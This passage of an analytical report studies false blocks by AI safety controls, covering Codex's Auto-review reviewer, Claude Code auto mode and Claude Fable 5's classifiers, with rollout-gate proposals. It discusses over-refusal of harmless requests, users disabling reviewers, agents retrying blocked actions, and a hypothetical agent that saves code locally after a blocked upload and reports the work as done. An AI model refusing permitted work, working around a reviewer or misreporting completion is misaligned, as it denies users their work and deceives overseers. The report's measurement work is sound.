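The denial rate per reviewed action also depends on how the operator sets up the sandbox. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI's own configuration automatically adds known development folders to the sandbox. Suppose another company leaves those folders out, and Auto-review has to check 1,440 actions instead of 720. If the extra actions are all harmless edits that it approves, the denial rate falls from 0.97% to 0.49%. Users still get seven denials, and they wait for twice as many checks.

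An operator therefore needs to report the share of actions reviewed alongside the denial rate. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox before loosening the reviewer. For example, a team could allow a specific test command to run without review, which is much safer than allowing every command that starts with "python".

### From actions to tasks

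The earlier example of a 200-action job assumed that false blocks are independent. Under the same assumption, if each action has a chance r of a false block, the chance of at least one in n actions is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The table applies this to the published rates. The Claude Code column assumes that every action counted goes to the reviewer, while the Codex columns count all actions, most of which do not go to the reviewer.

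| Actions in the task | Claude Code: at least one false block | Codex: at least one denial | Codex: at least one stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 33% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 55% | 13% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 87% | 30% | 14% |

The 33% chance of a false block in 100 actions can't be compared directly with the 3% chance that the task stops, so the two figures don't show that agents recover from ten blocks in eleven. They come from different products, and 100 actions in OpenAI's snapshot include only about seven reviewed ones. A Codex task with 100 reviewed actions would have about 1,400 actions in total and a 34% chance of stopping. Within OpenAI's own data, recovery roughly halves the number of interruptions, from 7 denials to 3 stops.

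Even that estimate is rough. If the snapshot's figures are actual counts, the 95% interval for the chance of a stop in 100 actions is about 0.6% to 8%. But the figures may be rounded from a larger sample, because Trębacz and colleagues also say that Codex finds an acceptable solution after "more than half" of denials.

False blocks tend to cluster. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, ten tasks with 100 reviewed actions each would have about four false blocks in total. If these fall in four different tasks, each agent may need only one retry, but if they all fall in one task, perhaps because it uses an unusual server, that task may stop.

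Both products stop after three blocks in a row, to prevent an agent from repeatedly attempting something dangerous. At a 0.4% false-block rate, three false blocks in a row would almost never happen if blocks were independent, but an agent often retries with a similar action. If each retry has a 40% chance of another false block, about 6% of tasks with 100 reviewed actions will reach the limit. If the chance is 10%, only about 0.4% will. An operator can therefore stop fewer tasks by making retries less likely to be falsely blocked, even if the original false-block rate stays the same.

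Claude Code also stops after 20 denials in a session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that never tried anything harmful would reach that limit after about 5,000 reviewed actions on average. Codex stops after 10 denials in the latest 50 reviews within a turn, which is the work it does in response to one message, so false blocks don't keep adding up over a long turn.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, reports that after mid-May 2026, about 10% of session transcripts at one customer, the software company Gusto, included a denial. If denials were independent and occurred at 0.4% per reviewed action, that rate would imply about 26 reviewed actions in a typical session. Gusto's sessions may be longer than that, with denials concentrated in a few of them.

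The 10% figure doesn't separate correct denials from false ones or show how many of those sessions finished their tasks. It therefore doesn't show that auto mode blocks harmful actions or that it avoids slowing legitimate work, though Vorwerck treats it as evidence of both.

### Recovery and completion

Anthropic says a false block "costs a single retry" and that the agent "usually finds an alternative path", but gives no recovery rate. OpenAI's recovery rate of more than half comes from internal use. In October 2026, Codex version 0.166.0 added clearer explanations of safety blocks and a choice of safer follow-up prompts, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). These changes may help users continue after a block, but the notes include no results.

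Recovery from a wrong block depends on whether the agent has another way to do the job. OpenAI instructs Codex not to work around a denial to get the same result, but to find a materially safer route or stop and ask. If Auto-review wrongly blocks a web search, Codex may find the same information in the project's files. But there may be no safer route if it wrongly blocks Codex from uploading finished code to the team's repository, and the task then stops just short of completion. An operator should therefore calculate recovery separately for each type of action.

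An agent can also continue after a block without finishing the task. If an upload is blocked, it might save the code locally and report that the work is done. The log would contain a denial followed by several successful actions, but the team would not have the code. The completion rate among tasks with a blocked action is a better measure than whether the agent continued.

The completion rate for blocked tasks needs a comparison group, because tasks that trigger the reviewer may be harder than average. Suppose a stricter reviewer blocks something in 1,000 non-harmful tasks, and 700 of them still meet the user's goal. In a randomly assigned comparison group, the same reviewer runs in shadow mode, recording what it would block without blocking it. It would have blocked something in another 1,000 non-harmful tasks, of which 850 succeed. The stricter reviewer has therefore lowered completion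 in these tasks by 15 percentage points, from 85% to 70%.

Unattended jobs need a separate completion rate. When Claude Code reaches its denial limit in a mode with no user to ask, it ends the process. A series of false blocks that someone at a keyboard might clear with one click could therefore end an overnight job with its remaining work undone.

### Added time

A reviewer slows a task because checks and retries take time and a stopped task waits for its user. In OpenAI's snapshot, a task of 100 actions averages 7.2 reviews, 0.04 denials from which the agent recovers, and 0.03 stops. Suppose a review takes 4 seconds, a recovery takes a minute, and a user who has left the agent running takes two hours to return.

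| Source of delay | Calculation | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 7.2 × 4 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Denials with recovery | 0.04 × 60 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Stops | 0.03 × 7,200 seconds | 216 seconds |

Stops account for almost 90% of the average delay, although about 97% of tasks are never stopped. The typical task takes about half a minute longer, but one that is stopped takes two hours longer. An operator that monitored only the reviewer's response time would miss most of the delay.

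Sometimes the reviewer takes too long and gives no decision. Codex reports these timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't mean the action is unsafe. Operators should also count them separately. If an overloaded server causes 500 timeouts, counting them as denials would make the reviewer seem too strict, and someone might loosen its policy when it only needed more computing power.

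### Overrides and switches to weaker protection

Codex users can override a recent denial with the "/approve" command, which covers one retry of exactly the same action. Auto-review checks the retry and can deny it again. Each override shows the operator a specific block that a user thought was wrong. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI monitors overrides in production, along with denial rates, the share of actions that need review, added delay and the commands that most often trigger a review.

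The override rate, overrides divided by denials, can be lower or higher than the false-block rate. Users may leave a wrong denial in place because they don't know about the override command, are away, or find it easier to do the step by hand. A hurried user may also override a correct denial. Reviewers should read samples of both overridden denials and those left in place. If one blocked command suddenly accounts for many overrides, it probably deserves attention even before anyone calculates a rate.

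Some frustrated users go further and turn off the protection. Trębacz and colleagues report that interruptions lead people to switch to Codex's Full Access mode, where the sandbox no longer limits the agent. They also found that "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users had written rules that allowed every command starting with "python". The operator should count such rules as well as switches to Full Access, because a broad rule can remove much of the protection while the user appears to remain in the safer mode. Having Auto-review off was one of the common conditions in July's unexpected file deletions, according to the OpenAI statement that Willison quoted.

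These switches can cancel out the benefit of a stricter reviewer. Suppose 9,500 of a product's 10,000 users have the reviewer on, and it catches 80% of harmful actions, while a stricter version would catch 90%. If harmful actions are equally common among all users, the improvement is gone once about 1,060 people, or 11% of those protected, turn the reviewer off. The actual number could be lower, because people who do risky work probably get more blocks, which gives them more reason to turn it off.

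When the people with the most false blocks turn the reviewer off, the average false-block rate falls among those who remain, even if the reviewer hasn't improved. The operator should therefore keep counting people in the group to which it originally assigned them, as with users who abandon a product. It should also record the direction of each switch, because some are moves to closer supervision. Vorwerck, for example, describes engineers who leave auto mode to approve actions by hand when working on live systems.

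### The July 2026 Codex rollback

In July 2026, a Codex update reportedly began to block code uploads, among other actions, by mistake. Vaughan writes in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that version 0.144.0 changed the instructions for Auto-review, which Codex's developers also call Guardian, and that the reviewer then treated ordinary uploads to private repositories as attempts to steal data. Version 0.144.2, released four days later on 13 July, restored the previous reviewer "after rolling back a prompting regression", according to OpenAI's note for that version, which Vaughan quotes.

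That note is good evidence of a rollback if Vaughan copied it accurately, but the quoted words do not identify which actions the reviewer had blocked. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026), an entry in an independent release tracker, confirms that the version came out on 9 July but does not mention a change to the reviewer. The main additions listed in Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (2026) do not include one either.

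Vaughan also cites complaints from Codex's public issue tracker as evidence of the scale of the problem. Judging by their titles, those complaints concern OpenAI's separate cybersecurity monitors, which caused the silent switch to GPT-5.2 in February, so they can't be used to estimate how many tasks the July update interrupted.

If the fault was as broad as Vaughan reports, a replay of recorded actions should have caught it before release. OpenAI already had records from its March test, including actions that its staff had approved. If it had run the old and new reviewers on 2,000 of those approved actions, and the old one had denied 20 and the new one 60, staff could have read only the actions on which the decisions differed. A release gate could limit the number of new false blocks and require every action on a short list of routine ones to pass.

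The list could be short. If the new reviewer blocked half of all ordinary uploads, a test on 20 recorded uploads would almost certainly reveal it. If it blocked 10%, there would be about a 12% chance that all 20 passed, so more examples are needed to detect faults that block fewer uploads. The test should also run the complete software. According to the quoted note, OpenAI restored the reviewer's request format and tool behaviour as well as its policy, and a test of the new instructions alone might have missed a fault in the format or the tool behaviour.

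A gate can stop a release that blocks routine work even though, as Vaughan argues, no set of tests can guarantee that changing a model's instructions will only improve its decisions.

A canary could have caught faults that appeared only on some users' computers. By the sample-size formula, detecting a rise in denials from 1% to 3% takes about 760 reviewed actions per group. At the review rate in OpenAI's snapshot, each group would need about 10,600 total actions. A popular coding agent would quickly reach that number across many different users.

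The test period before the public release may have been too short for this. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0-alpha.4* (2026) dates the last test version to ten hours before the public one, and it is unclear whether that version included the new reviewer. Even if it did, people who install test versions are volunteers and may use Codex differently from other users.

Codex runs on users' own computers, which also makes a rollback slower. OpenAI keeps the default review policy in Codex's open-source code and, by Vaughan's account, released the reversal as a new version. Anyone who did not update probably kept the faulty reviewer, so the four days may cover only the time until a fix was available, and the false blocks may have lasted longer for some users. If OpenAI had been able to switch reviewers from its servers, it could have assigned users to the old or new one at random and returned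 everyone to the old one at once.

### Auto mode becomes the default

By 7 August 2026, auto mode had become Claude Code's default setting. Vorwerck says Claude now works "9x longer between interruptions" than under the previous default, across all Claude Code usage. The article does not give the sample, the dates or the definition of an interruption.

A ninefold increase in the time between interruptions is plausible, because the previous default asked for approval before running commands. If an agent used to stop eight times an hour for permission and once to ask a question of its own, removing the permission prompts would make that time nine times as long. OpenAI claims that Codex stops for approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review. The two figures are not comparable if Anthropic counts interruptions other than approval requests.

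Fewer interruptions do not necessarily mean more finished work. An agent might misunderstand a request after ten minutes and spend the next 80 minutes building the wrong thing, when a permission prompt would have given the user a chance to notice the mistake. To measure productivity, Anthropic would need to compare completed tasks or useful hours of work between randomly assigned groups, which it could still do by keeping a small share of new users on the old default.

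Vorwerck supports the claim of greater productivity with accounts from three customers. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. An engineer at Gusto said his team had become more productive without compromising safety. These accounts show that auto mode can support long unattended jobs, but Anthropic chose the customers, and Vorwerck gives no completion rates or comparison with similar work under the old default.

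The change of default also makes the 0.4% false-block rate less reliable as a guide. Anthropic measured it on its own employees when auto mode was still opt-in. Auto mode's users now include staff at the health technology company Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February and connected it to its customer-service and sales software. Their work may trigger the reviewer more or less often than programming at Anthropic does. One Garner manager has also set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Those blocks are intentional, so they need a separate count.

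## Claude Fable 5: a broad control, complaints and later narrowing

Anthropic blocked legitimate work on purpose, and on a far larger scale, when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model was more capable than any the company had offered the public, and Anthropic worried that people could use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its classifiers therefore screened requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers to copy its abilities. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the app told the user. A fourth control weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about building advanced language models, without telling users.

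Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safety margin for cybersecurity as much larger than in any previous launch. Anthropic put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, according to the model's safety document, *System Card* (2026). Over the next three months, the company narrowed some of the controls, tightened another and took the model offline for 19 days.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on users |
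|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with broad classifiers | Almost all biology requests go to Opus 4.8 |
| 10 June | Anthropic agrees to make the hidden control visible | Flagged AI-development requests will go to Opus 4.8, with a notice |
| 12 June | Suspension after an export-control order | Nobody can use Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Return with a stricter cyber classifier | More false blocks in routine coding and debugging |
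| 7 August | Announcement of a narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with narrower cyber controls | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session |

### Complaints, a suspension and a return

Complaints began within a day, and Claburn (2026) collected several in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Mike Famulare, a disease modeller, reported that nearly every Claude Code session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn, including one where he typed only "hello!". Another user could not get help editing a security architect's CV, and an immunologist said that the word "cancer" set off the classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback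 on 10 June but got a normal answer soon afterwards.

These reports show that Fable 5 blocked some plainly harmless requests, but not how often. Claburn asked Anthropic for refusal figures and did not immediately get any. He put the number of users at 18 to 30 million, so even a rare error could produce many complaints.

On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because of a US government export-control order, not because of user complaints or a failed quality check. The government issued the order after learning that researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. It required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the export controls and the later return.

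The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter cyber classifier. Anthropic warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Within days, some users complained that the model was restricting their coding work more than before.

Complaint totals from June and July are a poor guide to the effect of the July classifier. Nobody could complain about a new block while the model was offline. Many subscribers could also use Fable 5 at no extra cost in June, but needed to buy usage credits after 7 July. Fewer complaints later in July could therefore reflect fewer users, or users with different work, rather than a better classifier. To isolate the classifier's effect, Anthropic would have needed to keep some randomly chosen users on the June version, which was probably impossible because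 the new classifier was part of the response to a government order. It could still have run both versions on the same recorded requests and published the difference.

### What the published rates measure

Anthropic has published four main figures for these controls, and each counts something different.

| Figure | What it counts | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggers | All Fable 5 sessions | Early data, published at launch |
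| About 0.03% | Traffic that the hidden control affects | All traffic, unit not stated | Estimate at launch |
| About 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks | The classifier at launch | Anthropic's tests in August |
| About 60% fewer | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session | The previous Fable 5 controls | Expected average in September |

None of these figures is a false-block rate. The 5% figure includes fallbacks that correctly stopped harmful requests, and Anthropic has not said what share of fallbacks were wrong. The company published the figure on launch day, so the data must predate the model's public release. Staff and early customers may have asked about biology more or less often than the public did.

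Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic counted sessions, not requests. Suppose 100 sessions contain 20 requests each, and five of those sessions include one flagged request. The fallback rate is then 5% of sessions but 0.25% of requests. Fallbacks may affect a larger share of requests, because a conversation in Anthropic's apps stays on the Opus model after a fallback until the user switches back. If the fifth request is flagged and the user doesn't switch back, Opus answers 16 of the 20 requests in each affected session, or 4% of all requests.

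According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check material that the user did not type: files, web search results and the assistant's memory of earlier conversations. One alarming sentence in a downloaded file could therefore trigger a model switch during a task unrelated to biology or hacking.

When a request to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API is flagged, it gets no answer unless the developer has set up a fallback. The API still returns status code 200, which normally means success, and gives the refusal as the reason for stopping, so developers can't find these blocks by counting error codes.

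### How a low average hides heavily blocked groups

Fable 5 could block almost all biology requests and still have a fallback rate below 5%, because few people use it for biology. Suppose 2% of 10,000 daily sessions are about biology, and 90% of those fall back. Those 180 fallbacks add 1.8 percentage points to the overall rate. If 1% of the other 9,800 sessions also fall back, the total is 278, or about 2.8%, and Anthropic could accurately say that more than 97% of sessions had no fallback.

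The published estimate for the hidden control, 0.03% of traffic, is also an average, so it doesn't show how much the control affected the organisations subject to it. Claburn quotes the original system card as saying that the affected traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the control would weaken responses to about 30% of their requests. If they were large customers that sent 2% of all traffic, the share would be about 1.5%.

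To find such groups, an operator could sort users by the topics of their requests before the launch, or by the profession they gave when they signed up. It can't use the classifier's decisions, because if it defines biology users as people whose requests the biology classifier flagged, all of them will have had a fallback.

### The dispute over the hidden control

Anthropic restricted AI-development work on Fable 5 because it worried the model would help other developers build models as risky as Anthropic's without equally strong safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. It hid the restriction because people can probe a visible one to find its limits, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could aim a hidden restriction more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Willison (2026) reproduces this explanation in *Anthropic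 Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

Many critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". *Understanding AI* reports concerns that academic researchers would no longer be able to test Fable 5 properly. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, says the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

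Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, also objected to the restriction. He thought it would increase the imbalance of power, because Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but calls the hidden method a serious mistake.

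Anthropic apologised on 10 June and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It kept the restriction, although Willison wanted the company to drop it. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

The choice between a hidden and a visible control depends partly on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the hidden control weakens answers to 100 legitimate requests a day, and a broader, visible one reroutes 300. The visible control is better for legitimate users if a hidden mistake does more than three times as much harm as a visible one. It probably does, because someone who sees a notice can reword the request or use another model, while someone who trusts a deliberately weakened answer may spend days looking for a fault in their own code or publish a misleading test of the model.

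Anthropic has not published the number of mistakes before or after the change. By September, it listed AI development, biology and distillation among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but did not give the rates. This suggests that the visible control did not cause many false blocks for long. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests in these three categories to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, so users can lose money as well as time when a request is wrongly blocked.

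Hiding a control also makes complaints less useful for finding its mistakes. Few people complain when they cannot see the control, and those who do can report only that the model is bad at programming. Once they learn that the control exists, they may blame it for ordinary bad answers, and the operator has to check its own records to find out when the control acted.

The protest against Fable 5's hidden control began with the paragraph on page 13 of the system card that disclosed it. People were objecting to the policy, and few could have known whether it had affected their own answers. The size of the protest is therefore good evidence that many people found the secrecy unacceptable, but it provides almost no information about the false-block rate.

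A fallback can be hard to notice even when it is announced. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find which answers came from Opus 4.8. Famulare called the switches on his account silent, although Anthropic says it informs users of every fallback.

### Deliberate blocks and mistakes

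Fable 5 probably blocked "hello!" and "What is protein?" for different reasons, though both seem equally harmless. Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a fallback on the protein question was consistent with its policy. No policy covered "hello!", and the cause of that block is unknown. The assistant's memory or some other detail of the account might have triggered the classifier, but Famulare said that Claude Code had not read any files or used any tools.

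An operator has to separate these cases because they need different remedies. Anthropic has published four categories of use that make this possible for cybersecurity.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment | What a block of legitimate work means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything | The policy is working as intended |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users | A deliberate false block |
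| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Usually a deliberate false block, within the safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow | A mistake, though the safety margin makes it more likely |

A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The tester's request may be identical to an attacker's, so even a more accurate classifier might not be able to tell the two apart from the text. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in who is doing the work and who authorised it, so the remedy is to verify the user rather than retrain the classifier.

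Retraining can help when the classifier blocks debugging. Anthropic says such blocks are likely to be "false positives as part of the safety margin". The company chose that margin knowing it would block some debugging, though it did not intend to block debugging.

Anthropic expects the classifier to block some low-risk requests and allow others, so a single block can't show whether the classifier made a mistake. Anthropic can only compare the share of these requests it blocks with the share it meant to block. If it meant to block 40%, for example, but blocks 70%, the classifier is too strict, even though each block looks permissible.

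Reviewers can apply these categories to a random sample of blocks. Suppose they read 400 and place 40 in the prohibited category, 120 in high-risk dual use, 160 in low-risk dual use and 80 in benign use. The benign blocks, 20% of the sample, are clear mistakes. Another 70% fall in the two dual-use categories, where the operator can help legitimate users only by changing its policy or verifying who they are. Retraining the classifier to stop blocking benign use would therefore leave most of the complaints unresolved.

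The false-positive rate also depends on what Anthropic counts as a mistake. Its help page lists biology among the areas with the lowest false-positive rates, but also says that a large fraction of dual-use biology queries fall back and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. Both statements can be true if Anthropic does not count deliberate blocks as false positives.

### What an 85% fall in fallbacks leaves out

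Anthropic narrowed the biology control in August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, made new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company said users would see far fewer fallbacks on everyday health and educational questions, such as how to interpret lab results.

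That average could hold even if nothing improved for professional biologists. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 daily sessions concern biology. Suppose 170 of them are about everyday health or education, 30 are professional research, and 90% of each kind fall back. That gives 153 everyday fallbacks and 27 professional ones. If the new classifier stops blocking everyday questions and changes nothing else, total fallbacks drop by 85%, from 180 to 27, but professional researchers still meet a fallback in 90% of their sessions. Anthropic did say that virology, toxicology and molecular design would continue to trigger fallbacks.

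In August, Anthropic applied the 85% fall to biology-related fallbacks in general, but *Made with Fable 5.1*, which it published in September, applies the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If only the September description is accurate, fallbacks across all biology requests probably fell by less.

An 85% fall in fallbacks also doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose 1,000 biology requests include 10 harmful ones, and the launch classifier flags 900 requests, including all 10. A replacement that flags 135 reduces fallbacks by 85%, but it might catch all 10 harmful requests or only five. The operator would record the same fall in both cases, and users would be equally satisfied.

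Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It did not publish a miss rate or the number of test requests. If it had tested 300 harmful requests without a miss, for example, it could have said with 95% confidence that the miss rate on similar requests was below about 1%. Running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests would have shown whether the narrowing had made misses more common.

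At launch, Anthropic published results from a test of whether the model could exploit flaws in the Chrome browser. The cyber controls flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. But the first flag came after an average of 27 turns, and the figure does not show how much useful work the model had done by then. It also dates from before Anthropic narrowed the cyber controls in September.

Part of the benefit of the August update may have come from the fallback model rather than the classifier. Biology requests that Fable 5 still blocks now go to Opus 5, which is newer and more capable than Opus 4.8. Users may therefore get better answers even if they see as many fallbacks as before, and the fallback rate doesn't measure that improvement.

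### Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and verified access

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. The company told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber controls. Anthropic calls these interventions false positives in its summary, but some of the drop comes from allowing requests that the old rules deliberately blocked. That change would reduce interventions even if the classifier were no better at telling harmful work from harmless work.

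Anthropic's baseline for Fable 5.1 was "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably means the stricter classifier from July. Suppose the cyber controls intervened 100 times a day at launch, and the July version raised this to 150. A 60% fall would then bring it to 60, which is 40% below the launch level. Anthropic has not published the size of the July increase, so users cannot tell how much of the September improvement reversed it.

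Anthropic's test results give some idea of how the controls affect task completion. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser controls and is available only to vetted users. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When the controls intervened on Fable 5.1, an Opus model did the work instead, so the difference is probably due mostly to the controls and partly to chance. The difference does not predict the effect on ordinary coding, because these tasks may involve security more often than most people's work does.

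Using a fallback model does not always prevent a task from failing. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on every task in which its controls intervened. It scored 17.1% overall, while Opus 5, a supposedly less capable model, scored 26.9%. Anthropic does not say how many tasks the controls affected, so it is unclear how much of the gap the controls caused.

Biology controls have meanwhile spread to Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 does not switch models for biology questions, but the more capable Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable 5's and sends dual-use biology requests to Opus 5. A toxicologist who upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could therefore start to see fallbacks while Anthropic was reporting fewer of them on Fable. An operator that tracks each product separately would miss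 this, because it would count the toxicologist as a lost user of Opus 5 and a new user of Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's main remedy for professionals is verified access. It had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program by 1 September, 12 weeks after Fable 5 launched. At that time, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that by November this programme and its cybersecurity equivalent were open to applications, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had been released. It lists Opus 5.5 among the models available to verified security teams, although the Opus help page still listed it as unavailable to them.

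Verified access can solve a problem that classifiers cannot, because it takes account of who is asking. But it helps only people whose applications succeed, and students or small foreign laboratories may have more trouble proving their purpose than a large American company. It also changes the fallback rate among the users who remain on Fable 5. If 20 of the 30 daily sessions by professional biologists moved to Mythos, Fable 5 would have about 18 fewer fallbacks a day with no change to its classifier. The operator should report how many people apply, how many it accepts and how long they wait, and keep rejected applicants in its count of false blocks.

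### Launching broad or waiting

Anthropic defends its decision to launch with the broad control rather than wait for better biology controls. It estimated that waiting would have kept Fable 5 from all users for weeks or months. In the example of 10,000 daily sessions, a delay would have denied the better model to about 9,700 sessions a day in order to avoid fewer than 300 fallbacks.

Even most biologists were better off than if Anthropic had waited to launch Fable 5, when they would have used Opus 4.8 for everything. After the launch, their biology requests fell back to Opus 4.8, but they could use Fable 5 for other work. Anyone who found the fallbacks too annoying could keep choosing Opus 4.8. Refusing the requests outright would have been much harder to defend.

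But the launch caused problems that a delay would have avoided. People lost time to fallbacks and sometimes paid for blocked requests, and users such as Famulare could not rely on getting Fable 5 even for harmless work outside biology. Releasing a more capable model also created a risk of misuse, which a broad control could reduce but not eliminate because no classifier catches everything. Whether Anthropic should have waited therefore depends more on how many harmful requests the classifiers miss than on how many harmless ones they block, and Anthropic has published much less about the misses.

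Another objection is that a company may feel little pressure to fix a control that affects only a small group. The evidence from Fable 5 is mixed. Anthropic announced the narrower biology classifier 59 days after the launch, and the model had been offline for 19 of those days, so everyday biology users did not wait very long. Coding users got a stricter control before they got a looser one. Professional biologists still had no general access to Fable 5's abilities in their field at the end of the summer.

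Live use might also help an operator narrow a control sooner by showing which harmless requests it blocks. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly for this purpose and asks users to report wrong blocks. In describing the August update, however, it credits rewritten rules, expert advice and new training data, and does not say how much the team learned from real requests or complaints. The company may have needed the launch to find the mistakes, or it might have been able to correct many of them beforehand by asking a few doctors and biology teachers for questions they would type, which would surely have included some like "What is protein?"

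## Gates for each stage and rules for pausing

With Fable 5, the first public sign of trouble was a wave of complaints. The table compares this with the other cases.

| Case | First signal | Time to response | What the operator reversed or changed | Missing measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix playback bug | Fewer videos starting in the test group | Alarm after 11 seconds | Not stated | None, but play delay alone would have missed it |
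| Constitutional Classifiers prototype | Estimated refusal of 44% of traffic | Before general release | Topic list, threshold, classifier model | Users' reactions to blocks |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Automated test | About 3 hours | Feature file | Bot scores and blocks, by file version |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Automated alert | 25 minutes | Shutdown of the test tool | Errors in a canary |
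| Codex decline, 2025 | Complaints | Weeks | Several small faults | Time to finish a whole task |
| Codex fallback, February 2026 | Complaints and one user's logs | Not published | Apparently a flagging bug | Share of answers from another model |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Complaints | 4 to 34 days | Three product changes | Quality in long or resumed sessions |
| Codex reviewer, July 2026 | Not published | 4 days | Reviewer's instructions and format | Replay of approved actions |
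| Fable 5 | Complaints | 1 day for the hidden control, 59 for biology | Secrecy, then the biology classifier | False-block rate by user group |

Automated alarms caught outright failures of videos or web pages within minutes. When users got weaker answers or were wrongly blocked, the first known signal was usually a complaint, and a remedy took between a day and two months. These are only the cases someone chose to write up, so they can't show how common the pattern is. But in most of them the operator could have collected the missing measure, and a plan that named it beforehand would have made someone check it.

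### No official threshold

Official guidance does not yet specify numbers for such a plan. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops and 87 papers for NIST, the US standards agency. It sets no numerical gate and lists performance baselines and thresholds as a gap. It reports that workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. It also leaves open how often to monitor and who should do it.

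Monitoring depends heavily on what a system is for. A false-block rate that is acceptable in a general chatbot could be too high in a hospital. The literature search ended in June 2025, so a newer standard may exist elsewhere. Google's engineering manuals have the closest thing to ready-made numbers, but they were written for server errors.

### A plan for one assistant

This example uses an invented assistant that handles 1,000,000 requests a day in 200,000 sessions. Ten requests a day are harmful. The current control catches eight of them and wrongly blocks 200 legitimate requests. A stricter version is expected to catch nine and wrongly block 500. The operator will accept a false-block rate of up to 0.1% of requests. The thresholds below are illustrative.

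| Stage | Deciding measure | Comparison | Minimum sample and time | Pass condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Requests on which the two versions disagree | Old version, same requests | 1,000,000 stored requests, 1 day | False blocks under 0.1%, and none on a list of 200 routine requests | Control's owner |
| Shadow mode | Reviewed false blocks, by user group | Old version, same requests | 7 million requests, 7 days; 400 flags reviewed, plus 100 per specialist group | Top of the 95% interval under 0.1% overall and 2% in each specialist group | Control's owner and product lead |
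| Staff | Whether notices, appeals and rollback work | A script of expected results | 2 days | Every step works, including a practice rollback | Engineer on duty |
| 1% canary | System errors and delay | Another 1%, old version | 10,000 requests per group, 24 hours | Under 0.2 points more errors, under 200 milliseconds more median delay | Engineer on duty |
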